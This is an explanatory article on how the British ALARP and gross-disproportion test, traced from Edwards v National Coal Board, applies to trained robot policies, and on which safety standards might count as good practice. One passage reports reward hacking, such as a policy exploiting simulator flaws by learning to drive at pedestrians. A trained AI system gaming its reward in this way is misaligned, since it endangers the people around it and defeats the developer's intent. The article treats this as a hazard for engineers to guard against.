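# What counts as a reasonably practicable risk reduction for a trained policy

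## The legal test and the systems it is applied to

British health and safety law rarely tells an employer exactly which precautions to take. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers and members of the public the work may affect "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, usually speaks of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, says the two phrases mean essentially the same thing.

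Judges worked out the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in disputes over timber props and machine guards. The phrase now also applies to machines controlled by trained policies. A trained policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations, which a computer has learned from data or from trial and error. Board minutes from HSE (2026) record that duty-holders (the people and organisations with the legal duty) must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from using AI. A firm that sends a delivery robot along a pavement must therefore decide, as a mine owner did in the 1940s, which further precautions it may lawfully leave out.

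### Edwards v National Coal Board

According to the Wikipedia entry *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) gives the fullest account of the litigation. The rock hid a fossilised tree that formed a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it. The owners had secured the sides along about half of the road's four hundred yards.

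The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that no reasonably practicable step would have prevented the failure.

The National Coal Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. It argued that there had been no sign of the defect, so the only way to guard against it was to prop or line every road in every mine, including the safe ones. This, it said, was an impossible burden. The plaintiff replied that expense was no defence and that the court should not hear evidence about the cost of labour and material. The trial judge found for the Board. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision, though all three judges accepted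 that cost could in principle excuse an owner.

Lawyers and regulators still repeat Lord Justice Asquith's formula. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the precaution requires, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds if the owner shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must do this before the accident, which rules out both hindsight and excuses made up afterwards.

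Let $B$ be the value of the harm that a measure would avoid and $S$ the sacrifice it requires. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the owner should adopt the measure if $B > S$. Under Asquith's test, the owner must adopt it unless $S$ is grossly larger than $B$, that is, unless $S > F \times B$ for some disproportion factor $F$ greater than 1. The judgments do not specify a value for $F$.

The Board lost because it had offered no adequate evidence of risk and sacrifice, either for that road or for its mines as a whole. The judges disagreed about which of the two should be assessed. Asquith was ready to consider either. Lord Justice Tucker would look mainly at the particular part of the mine, while keeping the owner's other obligations in view. He suggested that the Board might have defended itself by showing that it had a plan to secure all its roads, starting with the worst areas, and that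 the plan had not yet reached this pit. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured its whole length when they made it.

It often makes sense to assess a trained policy across the whole fleet, because a developer who retrains the policy will usually copy it to every robot. Both the benefit and the sacrifice to be weighed are then larger than for a single robot.

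### Who has to prove it, and why the disproportion must be gross

The duty-holder bears the burden of proof because of how Parliament wrote the duty. The 1911 Act stated an obligation and then allowed an excuse, and a defendant who relies on an excuse has to prove it. The 1974 Act works the same way. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers writing in the trade magazine SHP, explain that once a prosecutor has shown exposure to a risk, the employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. There is also a practical case for this rule. The owner of a mine or the developer of a robot knows what a further measure would cost and could have found out what it would save, while an injured stranger usually had neither that knowledge nor that opportunity. A developer who never estimated the effect of a stricter setting is in the same position as the Board.

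The weighting towards safety goes back to *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), in which an engineer had taken the guard off a machine for a few minutes to finish and test a repair, and another worker put his hand in the gears. Lord Atkin held that the owner had a defence, because the danger lasted so short a time and any other protection would have been disproportionate trouble. The trial judge had decided the opposite on the same facts, because it would have taken only a couple of trestles or planks to keep people out. Gilles sensibly infers from Atkin's wording that a test requiring disproportion, rather than a sacrifice slightly greater than the benefit, calls for a rough judgement and not a fine measurement.

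The test favours safety partly because estimates of rare harm are poor, and an error in one direction costs money while an error in the other can kill someone. HSE describes the process as adopting measures unless they involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, and denies that it is a simple balance of costs and benefits. Its own examples are extreme. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE gives no formula for the cases in between. It says only that the greater the initial risk, the more the sacrifice must exceed the benefit before the duty-holder can refuse. Tucker had made much the same remark in *Edwards*.

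Suppose a better sensor costs £30,000 and avoids harm worth £20,000 (figures invented for illustration). An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify buying it. Under the gross disproportion test, the duty-holder must buy it unless a cost 1.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and few people would say it is.

### The dispute over "grossly"

Whether the law requires *gross* disproportion is less settled than HSE's guidance implies. The doubt begins with *Marshall v Gotham*, a 1954 House of Lords decision about a miner killed when a large piece of a gypsum mine's roof fell. ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954) records that the owners had to make the roof secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". Miners tested the roof by tapping it with a long-handled hammer and listening. This normally worked very well, but the fault here was "slickenside",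 which left no gap behind the loose piece and so gave no warning sound. Slickenside had not occurred in the mine for twenty years. After the accident the owners began to use hydraulic props near the spot, and the plaintiff argued that they should have done so earlier.

The Law Lords disagreed with him. Lord Reid's reasons are still a good model of how to assess a precaution. The danger was very rare, and propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. The props would have given nothing like complete protection and might have lulled the miners into a false sense of security. Lord Reid also saw no more reason to expect slickenside at that place than anywhere else, so a duty to prop there would have meant a duty to prop generally.

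Elliott and Appleby point out that none of the judges in *Marshall* used the words "gross disproportion". Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk". They also note that *Edwards* was a civil claim that predates the 1974 Act, and that the Court of Appeal never had to apply its own formula because the Board had presented too little evidence to weigh. They conclude that there is no basis for requiring the disproportion to be gross.

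Their strongest authority is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a claim over deafness caused by factory noise. Lord Mance found for the employers and called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Two dissenting justices referred to the test.

*Marshall* is weaker evidence against the word than this suggests. Gilles shows that Lord Reid expressly agreed with what Asquith had said in *Edwards*. Reid then said that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances, and that a court should not lightly find it unreasonable where lives may be at stake. This reads as a restatement of Asquith's test rather than a rejection of it. The choice of word also probably made no difference on the facts, since the props were costly and only partly effective against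 a danger that had not materialised in two decades.

Elliott and Appleby also argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong, and they would let employers refuse measures at about a third of the civil threshold in criminal cases. They derive this from the prosecutor's burden of proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But they explain in the same article that the employer has to prove reasonable practicability, so the derivation fails.

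Later courts have tended to list the factors to be weighed without fixing how far cost must outweigh risk. According to the online case digest *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the House of Lords in *Austin Rover* (1990) named the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventive measures as the relevant factors. HSE's inspectors apply a test of gross disproportion, so a duty-holder who stops reducing risk when the cost is disproportionate, but not grossly so, is relying on a court to prefer Lord Mance's view.

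### Three regions of risk

Comparing risk with sacrifice would, on its own, allow any risk if reducing it required a large enough sacrifice. HSE prevents this with its tolerability framework, which it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended to workplace risks generally in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE draws the framework as a triangle divided into three regions, with risk increasing towards the top.

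HSE rules out any activity in the *unacceptable* region at the top, whatever its benefits, unless it can be modified to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The *tolerable* region below holds risks that people put up with for benefits such as employment or electricity, on the understanding that the duty-holder has assessed the risks properly, keeps them ALARP and reviews them periodically. The *broadly acceptable* region at the bottom holds risks comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life.

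For the risk of death to an individual, HSE gives guideline boundaries:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE warns against using these boundaries as rigid benchmarks and gives gas safety as an example. In the late 1990s the use of gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, below the lowest boundary. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because the public was concerned about tenants being put at risk to save a small sum. The framework is still in force. HSE said in 2025 that it was moving the text to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

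The duty to reduce risk still applies in the bottom region, although people often assume it stops there. HSE says that its inspectors would not usually seek further action there unless reasonably practicable measures are available, and that duty-holders must still reduce risk wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so. When the risk is tiny, $B$ is tiny, so even a modest sacrifice soon becomes grossly disproportionate, but a measure that requires almost no sacrifice may still be compulsory. For example, a light pavement robot moving at walking pace may well put any one pedestrian's yearly risk of death below one in a million, and the developer may still be able to reduce its collisions by changing a number in a file.

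### Two ways of showing compliance

Most duty-holders never calculate the balance between risk and sacrifice themselves. HSE says that in the great majority of cases, inspectors decide whether a risk is ALARP by looking at relevant good practice, meaning standards of control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a suitable case. The working assumption is that somebody struck the right balance when the practice was adopted. A duty-holder who wants to use a different measure must show that it controls the risk at least as well.

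Where the situation is complex, or the technology too new for any such standard to exist, the duty-holder turns to option appraisal, which HSE calls deciding from first principles. It follows whatever good practice there is, then considers what more it could do. The presumption is that it will take each further measure unless a comparison of risk with sacrifice justifies leaving it out. Common sense is often enough to make that comparison. If a measure is cheap and the reduction in risk is significant, the duty-holder should adopt it without further analysis. Formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts both the risk reduction and the sacrifice into money, is for less obvious cases, and even there HSE treats the result as one consideration among several.

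The appraisal also needs a starting point. HSE prefers the duty-holder's present situation or, where that is not possible, an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. For a trained policy, there will often be no such option, and the judgement of what is reasonably practicable then has to rest mainly on the appraisal.

### The trained policy and its budget

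A robot that delivers parcels along pavements, for example, receives observations several times a second, such as camera images and its distance from nearby objects. Its policy $\pi$ turns them into an action, here a speed and a direction. The developer trains the policy rather than programming each response. The developer runs the robot through a very large number of missions, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that actions that led to good results become more likely.

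"Good" needs a definition that a computer can add up. The developer assigns a reward $r_t$ at each moment $t$, for instance for progress towards the customer's door. Collisions go into a separate account: $c_t$ is 1 at a moment when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. Over a mission that lasts $T$ steps, the averages that the policy can expect are

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]$$

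and the training problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The limit $d$ is the cost budget. Engineers use "cost" here to mean measured harm, while the money and trouble of a precaution, which lawyers would call its cost, is the sacrifice. To use invented figures, if $d$ is 0.001, or one collision per thousand deliveries, and the fleet makes 200,000 deliveries a year, the developer has accepted up to 200 expected collisions a year.

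A common way to solve the problem is to enforce the limit through a penalty. The algorithm maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty for each expected collision. After each batch of missions, it raises $\lambda$ if there were more collisions than the limit allows, which makes the policy more cautious, and lowers $\lambda$ if there were fewer, which makes the policy speed up again.

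The training problem and the legal duty differ at the last step. The formula does not reward a policy for doing better than $d$, so if speed earns reward and also causes collisions, training will tend to use up the whole budget. A legal limit on risk works differently. For some hazardous substances, under the regulations that HSE described in 2001, employers had to keep exposure below a set maximum and then reduce it as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. A developer who proves that $J_C(\pi) \le d$ has shown that the robot stays within the limit, but must also prove that $d$ was low enough.

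Four adjustments can reduce the number of collisions. *More training* gives the policy more practice, especially in situations it handles badly. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action the policy chooses and blocks or replaces it if the estimated chance of a collision exceeds a threshold, which the developer can lower. A *tighter budget* means choosing a smaller $d$ and retraining the policy. A *larger margin* increases the distance the robot must keep from people and obstacles, for example from 50 to 60 centimetres.

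A pit prop is either fitted or not, so an owner who had timbered all four hundred yards of the road at Marine Colliery could say that the job was done. The robot's settings have no such end point. Someone can propose 61 centimetres after 60, and another million practice missions after the first extra million. Each step may involve little sacrifice, and the presumption favours taking it.

The dispute over whether the sacrifice must be "grossly" disproportionate also matters more for a setting that can be adjusted by degrees than it did in the mines. A single decision about props has one ratio of sacrifice to benefit, which is often so high or so low that the word "grossly" makes no difference. When a developer adjusts a setting gradually, each step has its own ratio. The first steps usually remove the most harm for the least sacrifice, and the ratio then rises past 1 towards whatever value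 of $F$ counts as gross. A developer who stops at plain disproportion will therefore release a different robot from one who stops at gross disproportion.

In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement formulate the test as a comparison over a finite list of designs. A design passes if no other design on the list is safer and either cheaper or more expensive by an amount that is not grossly disproportionate to the safety gain. They concede that the list may not contain an ALARP design. For props, this is mainly because an engineer might fail to think of an option. When a margin can take any value, whoever draws up the list has to pick a few values, and the one the law requires may lie between two of them.

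## Finding good practice when little is established

The search for a recognised standard comes before any comparison of risk with sacrifice. If such a standard fixed the width of a pavement robot's safety margin, the developer would apply that width and have little need to list possible widths, and HSE's inspectors would normally accept the result. Even an unsuccessful search helps, because it usually turns up rules for part of the machine, such as its brakes or battery.

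### What HSE accepts as good practice

Inspectors use HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) to judge the candidates for good practice. A published standard counts as good practice only if HSE recognises it as satisfying the law and it fits the case.

Approved Codes of Practice carry the most legal weight. If prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. An employer who follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. HSE also relies on its own guidance. It may recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and guidance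 that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its sector. A sector's established but unwritten way of working can also count as good practice if it meets the same conditions.

Paragraph 3.9 of the guidance lists those conditions. Whoever formulated the practice must have considered the risks to individuals and society, public concern, the sacrifice and the benefits, and what the controls can technically achieve. The practice must rely as much as possible on inherent safety, avoiding the risk altogether and physical engineering controls at the source, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. Its scope must be clear, and it must be possible to specify it clearly, either on paper or as a well-defined practice that a sector has adopted.

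The preference for control at source is hard to reconcile with a trained policy. The kinetic energy of a moving robot is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a 40-kilogram robot carries 45 joules at 1.5 metres per second and about 11 joules at half that speed (figures invented for illustration). A governor that caps the motor's speed limits this energy in any collision, whatever the policy has learned. Penalising collisions during training only makes them rarer, and only to the extent that the training missions resembled the street. A practice that consisted entirely of training techniques would do badly on this condition, as would one that relied on a remote operator to watch a screen and press a stop button.

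HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. An inspector would not expect every robot to match the most cautious one on the market. But HSE suggests that designers of new plant compare their work with the levels of safety that best-practice designs have achieved, which can give a developer ideas. If a competitor's extra sensor is reasonably practicable, the developer must fit it, even if only the best firms do so.

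A duty-holder who departs from good practice must use an alternative that is at least as safe, so $R_a \le R_g$, where $R_a$ is the risk under the alternative and $R_g$ is the risk under good practice. Saving money will not normally justify a higher risk, because HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides. For a trained policy, $R_a$ is hard to estimate, and there may be no recognised practice from which to calculate $R_g$.

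### When good practice covers only part of the case

HSE warns that following good practice may not be enough where the risk is high or the situation complex, for instance where a single event could harm many people and the practice only partly covers the circumstances. Paragraph 3.8 gives five steps for such cases. Suppose a chemical company wants a trained policy to control coolant flow in a reactor that could explode.

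1. The company reviews its accident scenarios and its arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them. It has to add scenarios in which the policy makes the mistake, as well as those in which a pump or an operator does.
2. It identifies the relevant good practice. There is plenty for the vessel, the relief valve and the emergency shutdown, and perhaps none for the policy.
3. It complies with that good practice as far as it applies. The policy's arrival is no reason to remove the relief valve.
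4. It asks whether any other measures would be effective in reducing the risk further. More training, a tighter budget, a stricter filter and a larger margin all come in here.
5. It works out which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and implements them.

In the first three steps, the company can rely mostly on good practice to justify its decisions about the plant. There is very little good practice for the policy's settings, so the company has to justify those itself in the last two steps.

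Where the potential consequences are high, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. A demonstration that $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is an argument about probability. Even with a very small $d$, the company could still have to explain why the emergency shutdown reads the same temperature sensor as the policy, since one broken sensor would disable both. A delivery robot is unlikely to kill many people at once, so its developer can expect HSE to give more weight to collision statistics.

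### Functional-safety standards

The obvious candidates are the functional-safety standards, which cover electrical and computer systems whose failure could hurt someone. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. IEC 61508 sets levels of risk, in a sense. The developer assesses the hazard, works out how much protection a safety function must provide, and assigns the function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours.

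A conventional developer then uses the techniques that the standard recommends for that level, but these don't suit a trained policy. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that AI algorithms are built by very different methods. Programmers normally break a safety requirement into small pieces, then write and test code for each one. Nobody does this for a trained policy, whose requirements are implicit in its data or its reward. The developer therefore has to fill the gap with other safety arguments. The IET working group, which included former inspectors from HSE and the nuclear regulator, found no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. It also warned that following its guidance might not be enough to comply with the law.

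Standards bodies know about the gap, and a project proposal on the website of BSI, the UK's national standards body, gives it as a reason for writing a new document. The first result was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, which describes risk factors and available methods. As the safety consultancy exida (2025) points out, the report contains no requirements, so there is nothing to comply with.

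ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, lists three uses of AI within that part's scope, which a delivery robot can illustrate. The trained policy might perform the safety function itself by deciding when to brake for a pedestrian. A conventional laser scanner might cut the motor whenever the policy drives too close to someone. Or engineers might use AI to design and test the scanner. The second use, with the independent scanner, best fits HSE's conditions because it puts an engineering control between the policy and the pedestrian.

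TS 22440 was still unfinished in the middle of 2026. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April. At the end of June the consultancy Reynolds & Moore was still working from a draft, and it warned in its webinar notice, *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), that the content might change. A draft that may still change does not meet HSE's condition about clear specification. Part 1 is planned to cover mostly process, in the form of methods, techniques and architectures for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. The developer would presumably still take the integrity level from those standards.

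Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* describes its scope as running from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for the final safety argument. The specification works alongside ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers follow the usual development cycle and allocate AI-related safety requirements to the AI system.

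The developer derives those requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources the developer should use, including the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Its worked example is a module that detects whether a self-driving car is still inside the area it was designed for. ISO/PAS 8800 sets a process, but the level of risk depends on what the developer puts into it, so two developers could follow the process faithfully and derive margins of 50 and 60 centimetres.

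A newer project aims to set a level as well. In September 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported that China had approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that one of the most important measures for automated driving was a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and the situations in which they work. If three subsystems shared it equally, and a failure of any one counted as an incident, each could fail about once in 30,000 hours.

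Li's figure is ten times the highest rate IEC 61508 allows for its lowest integrity level. The two are not strictly comparable, because Li did not say that every incident would be dangerous, but a published number can be much looser than a reader might assume. A British developer who met Li's figure would still have to reduce the risk further wherever that was reasonably practicable.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

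The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, has published guidance that deals directly with policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Engineers usually cite this guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), by its number, SCSC-153B. SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, the web page of the group that wrote it, presents it as a first step towards recognised good practice.

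SCSC-153B contains 44 objectives at three levels: the learned computation, the architecture around it (health checks on sensors, for example) and the complete platform. SCSC discusses each objective and gives optional examples of how a developer might meet it. At the platform level, the developer must justify every use of AI. SCSC sees a strong safety argument for using more traditional techniques wherever possible, which fits well with HSE's preference for engineering controls.

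Much of the reinforcement-learning material concerns the simulator. A policy trained in a simulator may exploit a flaw that does not exist in the real world. For instance, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot may learn to drive straight at people. SCSC suggests training in one simulator and testing in another, but says that keeping two is likely to be expensive and that comparing their results is likely to be difficult. It also tells developers to check whether conditions in service differ from those in training, and to watch for "reward hacking", in which the policy earns reward in a way the developer did not intend.

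SCSC offers a simple way to measure how thoroughly a policy has been tried out, which is to count the different pairs of situation and action. Where results vary by chance, the developer has to try the same pair several times. For a robot, this count gives no natural stopping point. Suppose the developer sorts each of twelve sensor readings into ten bands and allows forty combinations of speed and direction (all figures invented). That makes 40 trillion pairs, and a million practice missions of 3,000 steps each could reach at most about one in 13,000 of them. Many of the pairs will never occur on a street, so the low fraction proves little by itself, and SCSC does not specify what fraction would be enough.

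SCSC-153B also does not set a tolerable level of harm. One objective is that the developer should measure the algorithm's performance objectively, but the people who specify the whole system decide what performance is required and must define "acceptably safe" for their own platform. SCSC-153B therefore sets only a process, and defines it rather loosely. A later version, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), still uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and users must explain and justify how they have interpreted them.

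SCSC's advice on tailoring, or adjusting the effort to the danger, is more useful for showing that a risk is ALARP. All the objectives apply to every system, but a developer may put less effort into less critical systems. Where the right amount of effort is unclear, SCSC suggests recording each technique that could plausibly have increased confidence but was not used, and why. It expects very strong reasons for leaving out such a technique on a highly critical system. The Board in *Edwards* lost because it had no such record for its unpropped road.

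An appendix illustrates the idea with two grades, "Basic" and "Very High", and only the higher grade includes checking that performance measures are robust against reward hacking. That seems a poor fit for a delivery robot, which may well be low-criticality but whose behaviour all comes from pursuing reward. SCSC says it has less confidence in this appendix than in the objectives.

According to the SCSC document, developers had applied its objectives in a number of projects by 2022, but SCSC did not yet consider them "proven through use", and it was often unclear how best to meet an objective or show that one had been met. The University of York's *SACE* recommends the document as complementary guidance on best practice for autonomous systems. A university's recommendation may help to persuade HSE, but it does not replace HSE's own recognition.

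### Regulators' statements and developers' habits

Statements from regulators carry authority but have so far contained little that a developer could apply to a setting. HSE's board minutes confirm that duty-holders' legal duty to manage risk includes risks from AI, but they describe no particular control. In 2024 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published a joint paper with its American and Canadian counterparts on developing AI systems for nuclear use. The paper discusses subjects such as human factors, system architecture and management over the system's life, but sets no failure rate. A robot developer would also have trouble arguing that advice for nuclear sites was meant to cover robots on pavements.

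The remaining candidate for good practice is what developers habitually do. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes people who put some data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. Kindermann, head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, wants them to learn about managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that a concept is valid. He is giving his impression rather than survey results, but this habit would fail nearly all of HSE's conditions because nobody has weighed the risk, defined the scope or specified the method.

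Suppose every firm in the sector keeps its robots 50 centimetres away from pedestrians (an invented figure). HSE can accept a well-defined, sector-wide practice like this even if it is unwritten. HSE's assumption that somebody struck the right balance is usually fair in an old industry, because accidents, insurers and inspectors have had decades to correct a bad habit. The miners' hammer test in *Marshall v Gotham*, for example, had long experience behind it. But the robot firms may have copied the first of them to publish a number. If nobody ever compared 50 centimetres with 60, the practice fails the first condition in paragraph 3.9, however many firms share it.

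A practice common among developers is still evidence, though mainly against a developer who falls short of it. If all of a firm's competitors use a safety filter, the firm will struggle to show that the sacrifice involved in using one is grossly disproportionate. A court can infer very little from the competitors' practice about whether a stricter filter was also practicable.

The table sets the candidates against HSE's conditions.

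| Candidate | Weighs risk, sacrifice and feasibility | Prefers control at source | Clear scope that includes a pavement robot's policy | Clearly specified | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Risk, through integrity levels | Yes | Partly: its techniques do not suit trained policies | Yes | A level, once the developer has assessed the hazard, and a process |
| TS 22440 (draft) | Too early to judge | Allows for independent non-AI protection | Probably | Not until the text is final | A process |
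| ISO/PAS 8800 | Risk, through ISO 26262 | Partly, through architectural measures | No: road vehicles only | Yes | A process |
| SCSC-153B | Adjusts effort to criticality | Yes, favours traditional techniques | Yes, deliberately broad | Loosely | A process |
| Regulators' statements | In general terms | In general terms | Varies | No | Neither |
| Developers' habits | Rarely on record | Rarely | Seldom defined | Sometimes | Usually neither; occasionally a setting |

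None of them meets every condition for the policy in a pavement robot, but several would still help at the second and third of HSE's five steps. A developer who ignored them all would need strong reasons for doing so.

### Borrowing a benchmark

When nothing qualifies as good practice, the developer can look at the conventional system that the policy replaces. If a hand-written program previously steered the robot and followed good practice, that program provides the missing $R_g$, and the trained policy must be at least as safe.

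Totals can hide a change in the kind of harm. Suppose the old program caused 100 collisions a year, ten of them with people, and the trained policy causes 90, thirty of them with people. The policy causes fewer collisions but does worse on any sensible measure of injury. SCSC warns that learned components may fail in new ways, or in familiar ways much more often, so a shift like this is quite possible. It is particularly concerned about silent failures, in which a component is confident but wrong.

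The old system can also set too low a standard. Its good practice reflected the cost of improvements when each one took more hours of programming. Retraining a policy with a smaller $d$ may cost far less, so a developer who only matches the old program may leave out measures that are now cheap. Kindermann expects that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but he can imagine one day having to explain why he had *not* used AI when it would have prevented an accident.

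Another possibility is to borrow from a similar industry, the closest being self-driving cars or warehouse vehicles, but their practices may not fit a delivery robot. Warehouse staff are trained and can keep to marked lanes, whereas the robot shares the pavement with toddlers and dogs. The same hourly incident rate also corresponds to a different rate per kilometre. One incident per 10,000 hours is one per 500,000 kilometres for a car averaging 50 kilometres an hour, but one per 50,000 kilometres for a robot at walking pace. Safe states differ too. SCSC points out that a self-driving car is not necessarily safe when it stops, since it may have stopped on a level crossing. A stationary delivery robot is usually harmless, unless it has forced a wheelchair user into the road.

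The last resort is to argue from first principles, which IET accepts where there are no standards or recognised codes. It recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. An argument from first principles addresses the specific machine and the pavement it uses, but nearly all the evidence comes from the developer, who chooses the accident scenarios, builds the simulator and estimates how much harm each further measure would prevent. If the simulated pedestrians always step aside, a larger margin will prevent almost no collisions in the simulation. The developer can then wrongly reject the larger margin in good faith, based on that result.

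## What AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 say about how much is enough

An inspector can check an argument from first principles only if the developer sets out each step with its evidence. The developer can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose rules already require one.

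AMLAS and SACE, two methods from the University of York, help developers of autonomous systems write a safety case. AMLAS covers a machine-learned component, and SACE covers the whole system. UL 4600, an American standard, gives criteria for judging the safety case of a driverless vehicle.

A safety case can be sound and still fail to show that a risk is ALARP. For each document, a British developer therefore needs to know where the acceptable level of risk comes from, what the developer has to justify, and whether anything obliges the developer to reduce the risk further after meeting a requirement.

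### AMLAS and its stop-sign detector

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, such as object detectors, and it runs alongside development in six stages:

1. *Scoping.* The team describes the component, the machine and its surroundings, and decides which of the machine's safety requirements the component must meet.
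2. *Requirements.* Engineers translate these into measurable targets for a learned model.
3. *Data.* The team specifies and gathers data for training and testing, plus a separate set for verification.
4. *Learning.* Developers train candidate models, test them and choose one.
5. *Verification.* The team checks the chosen model against data that played no part in its development.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, test it in the machine and monitor it in service.

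At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its own claims and evidence. The completed templates make up the safety case for the component.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes the machine's safety requirements, "including acceptable risk targets", as an input that domain experts or regulations should supply before the first stage. The suggested sources for a criterion are an existing system whose performance the new one should match or beat, established standards for safety-critical systems, and the views of people who know the setting well. Those views may rest on science, the law, earlier failures or just personal experience, and for a pavement robot much could depend on personal experience.

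The component's safety case then contains an explicit assumption that the machine's safety process has identified the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole machine to support this assumption with a full argument. This division is reasonable, but someone who reads only the component's safety case will find the level of risk assumed without argument.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. If the limit is $M$ missed signs and the car meets $N$ signs over that distance, it may miss any one sign with a probability of at most $M/N$. With invented figures, a limit of one miss per 100,000 miles (0.01 per 1,000 miles) and 50 signs per 1,000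 miles would give $0.01/50$, or one sign in 5,000.

The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches. The team therefore also has to consider the frame rate, how the car combines successive results, and how much room it needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. The example arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
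- The chance that it reports a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

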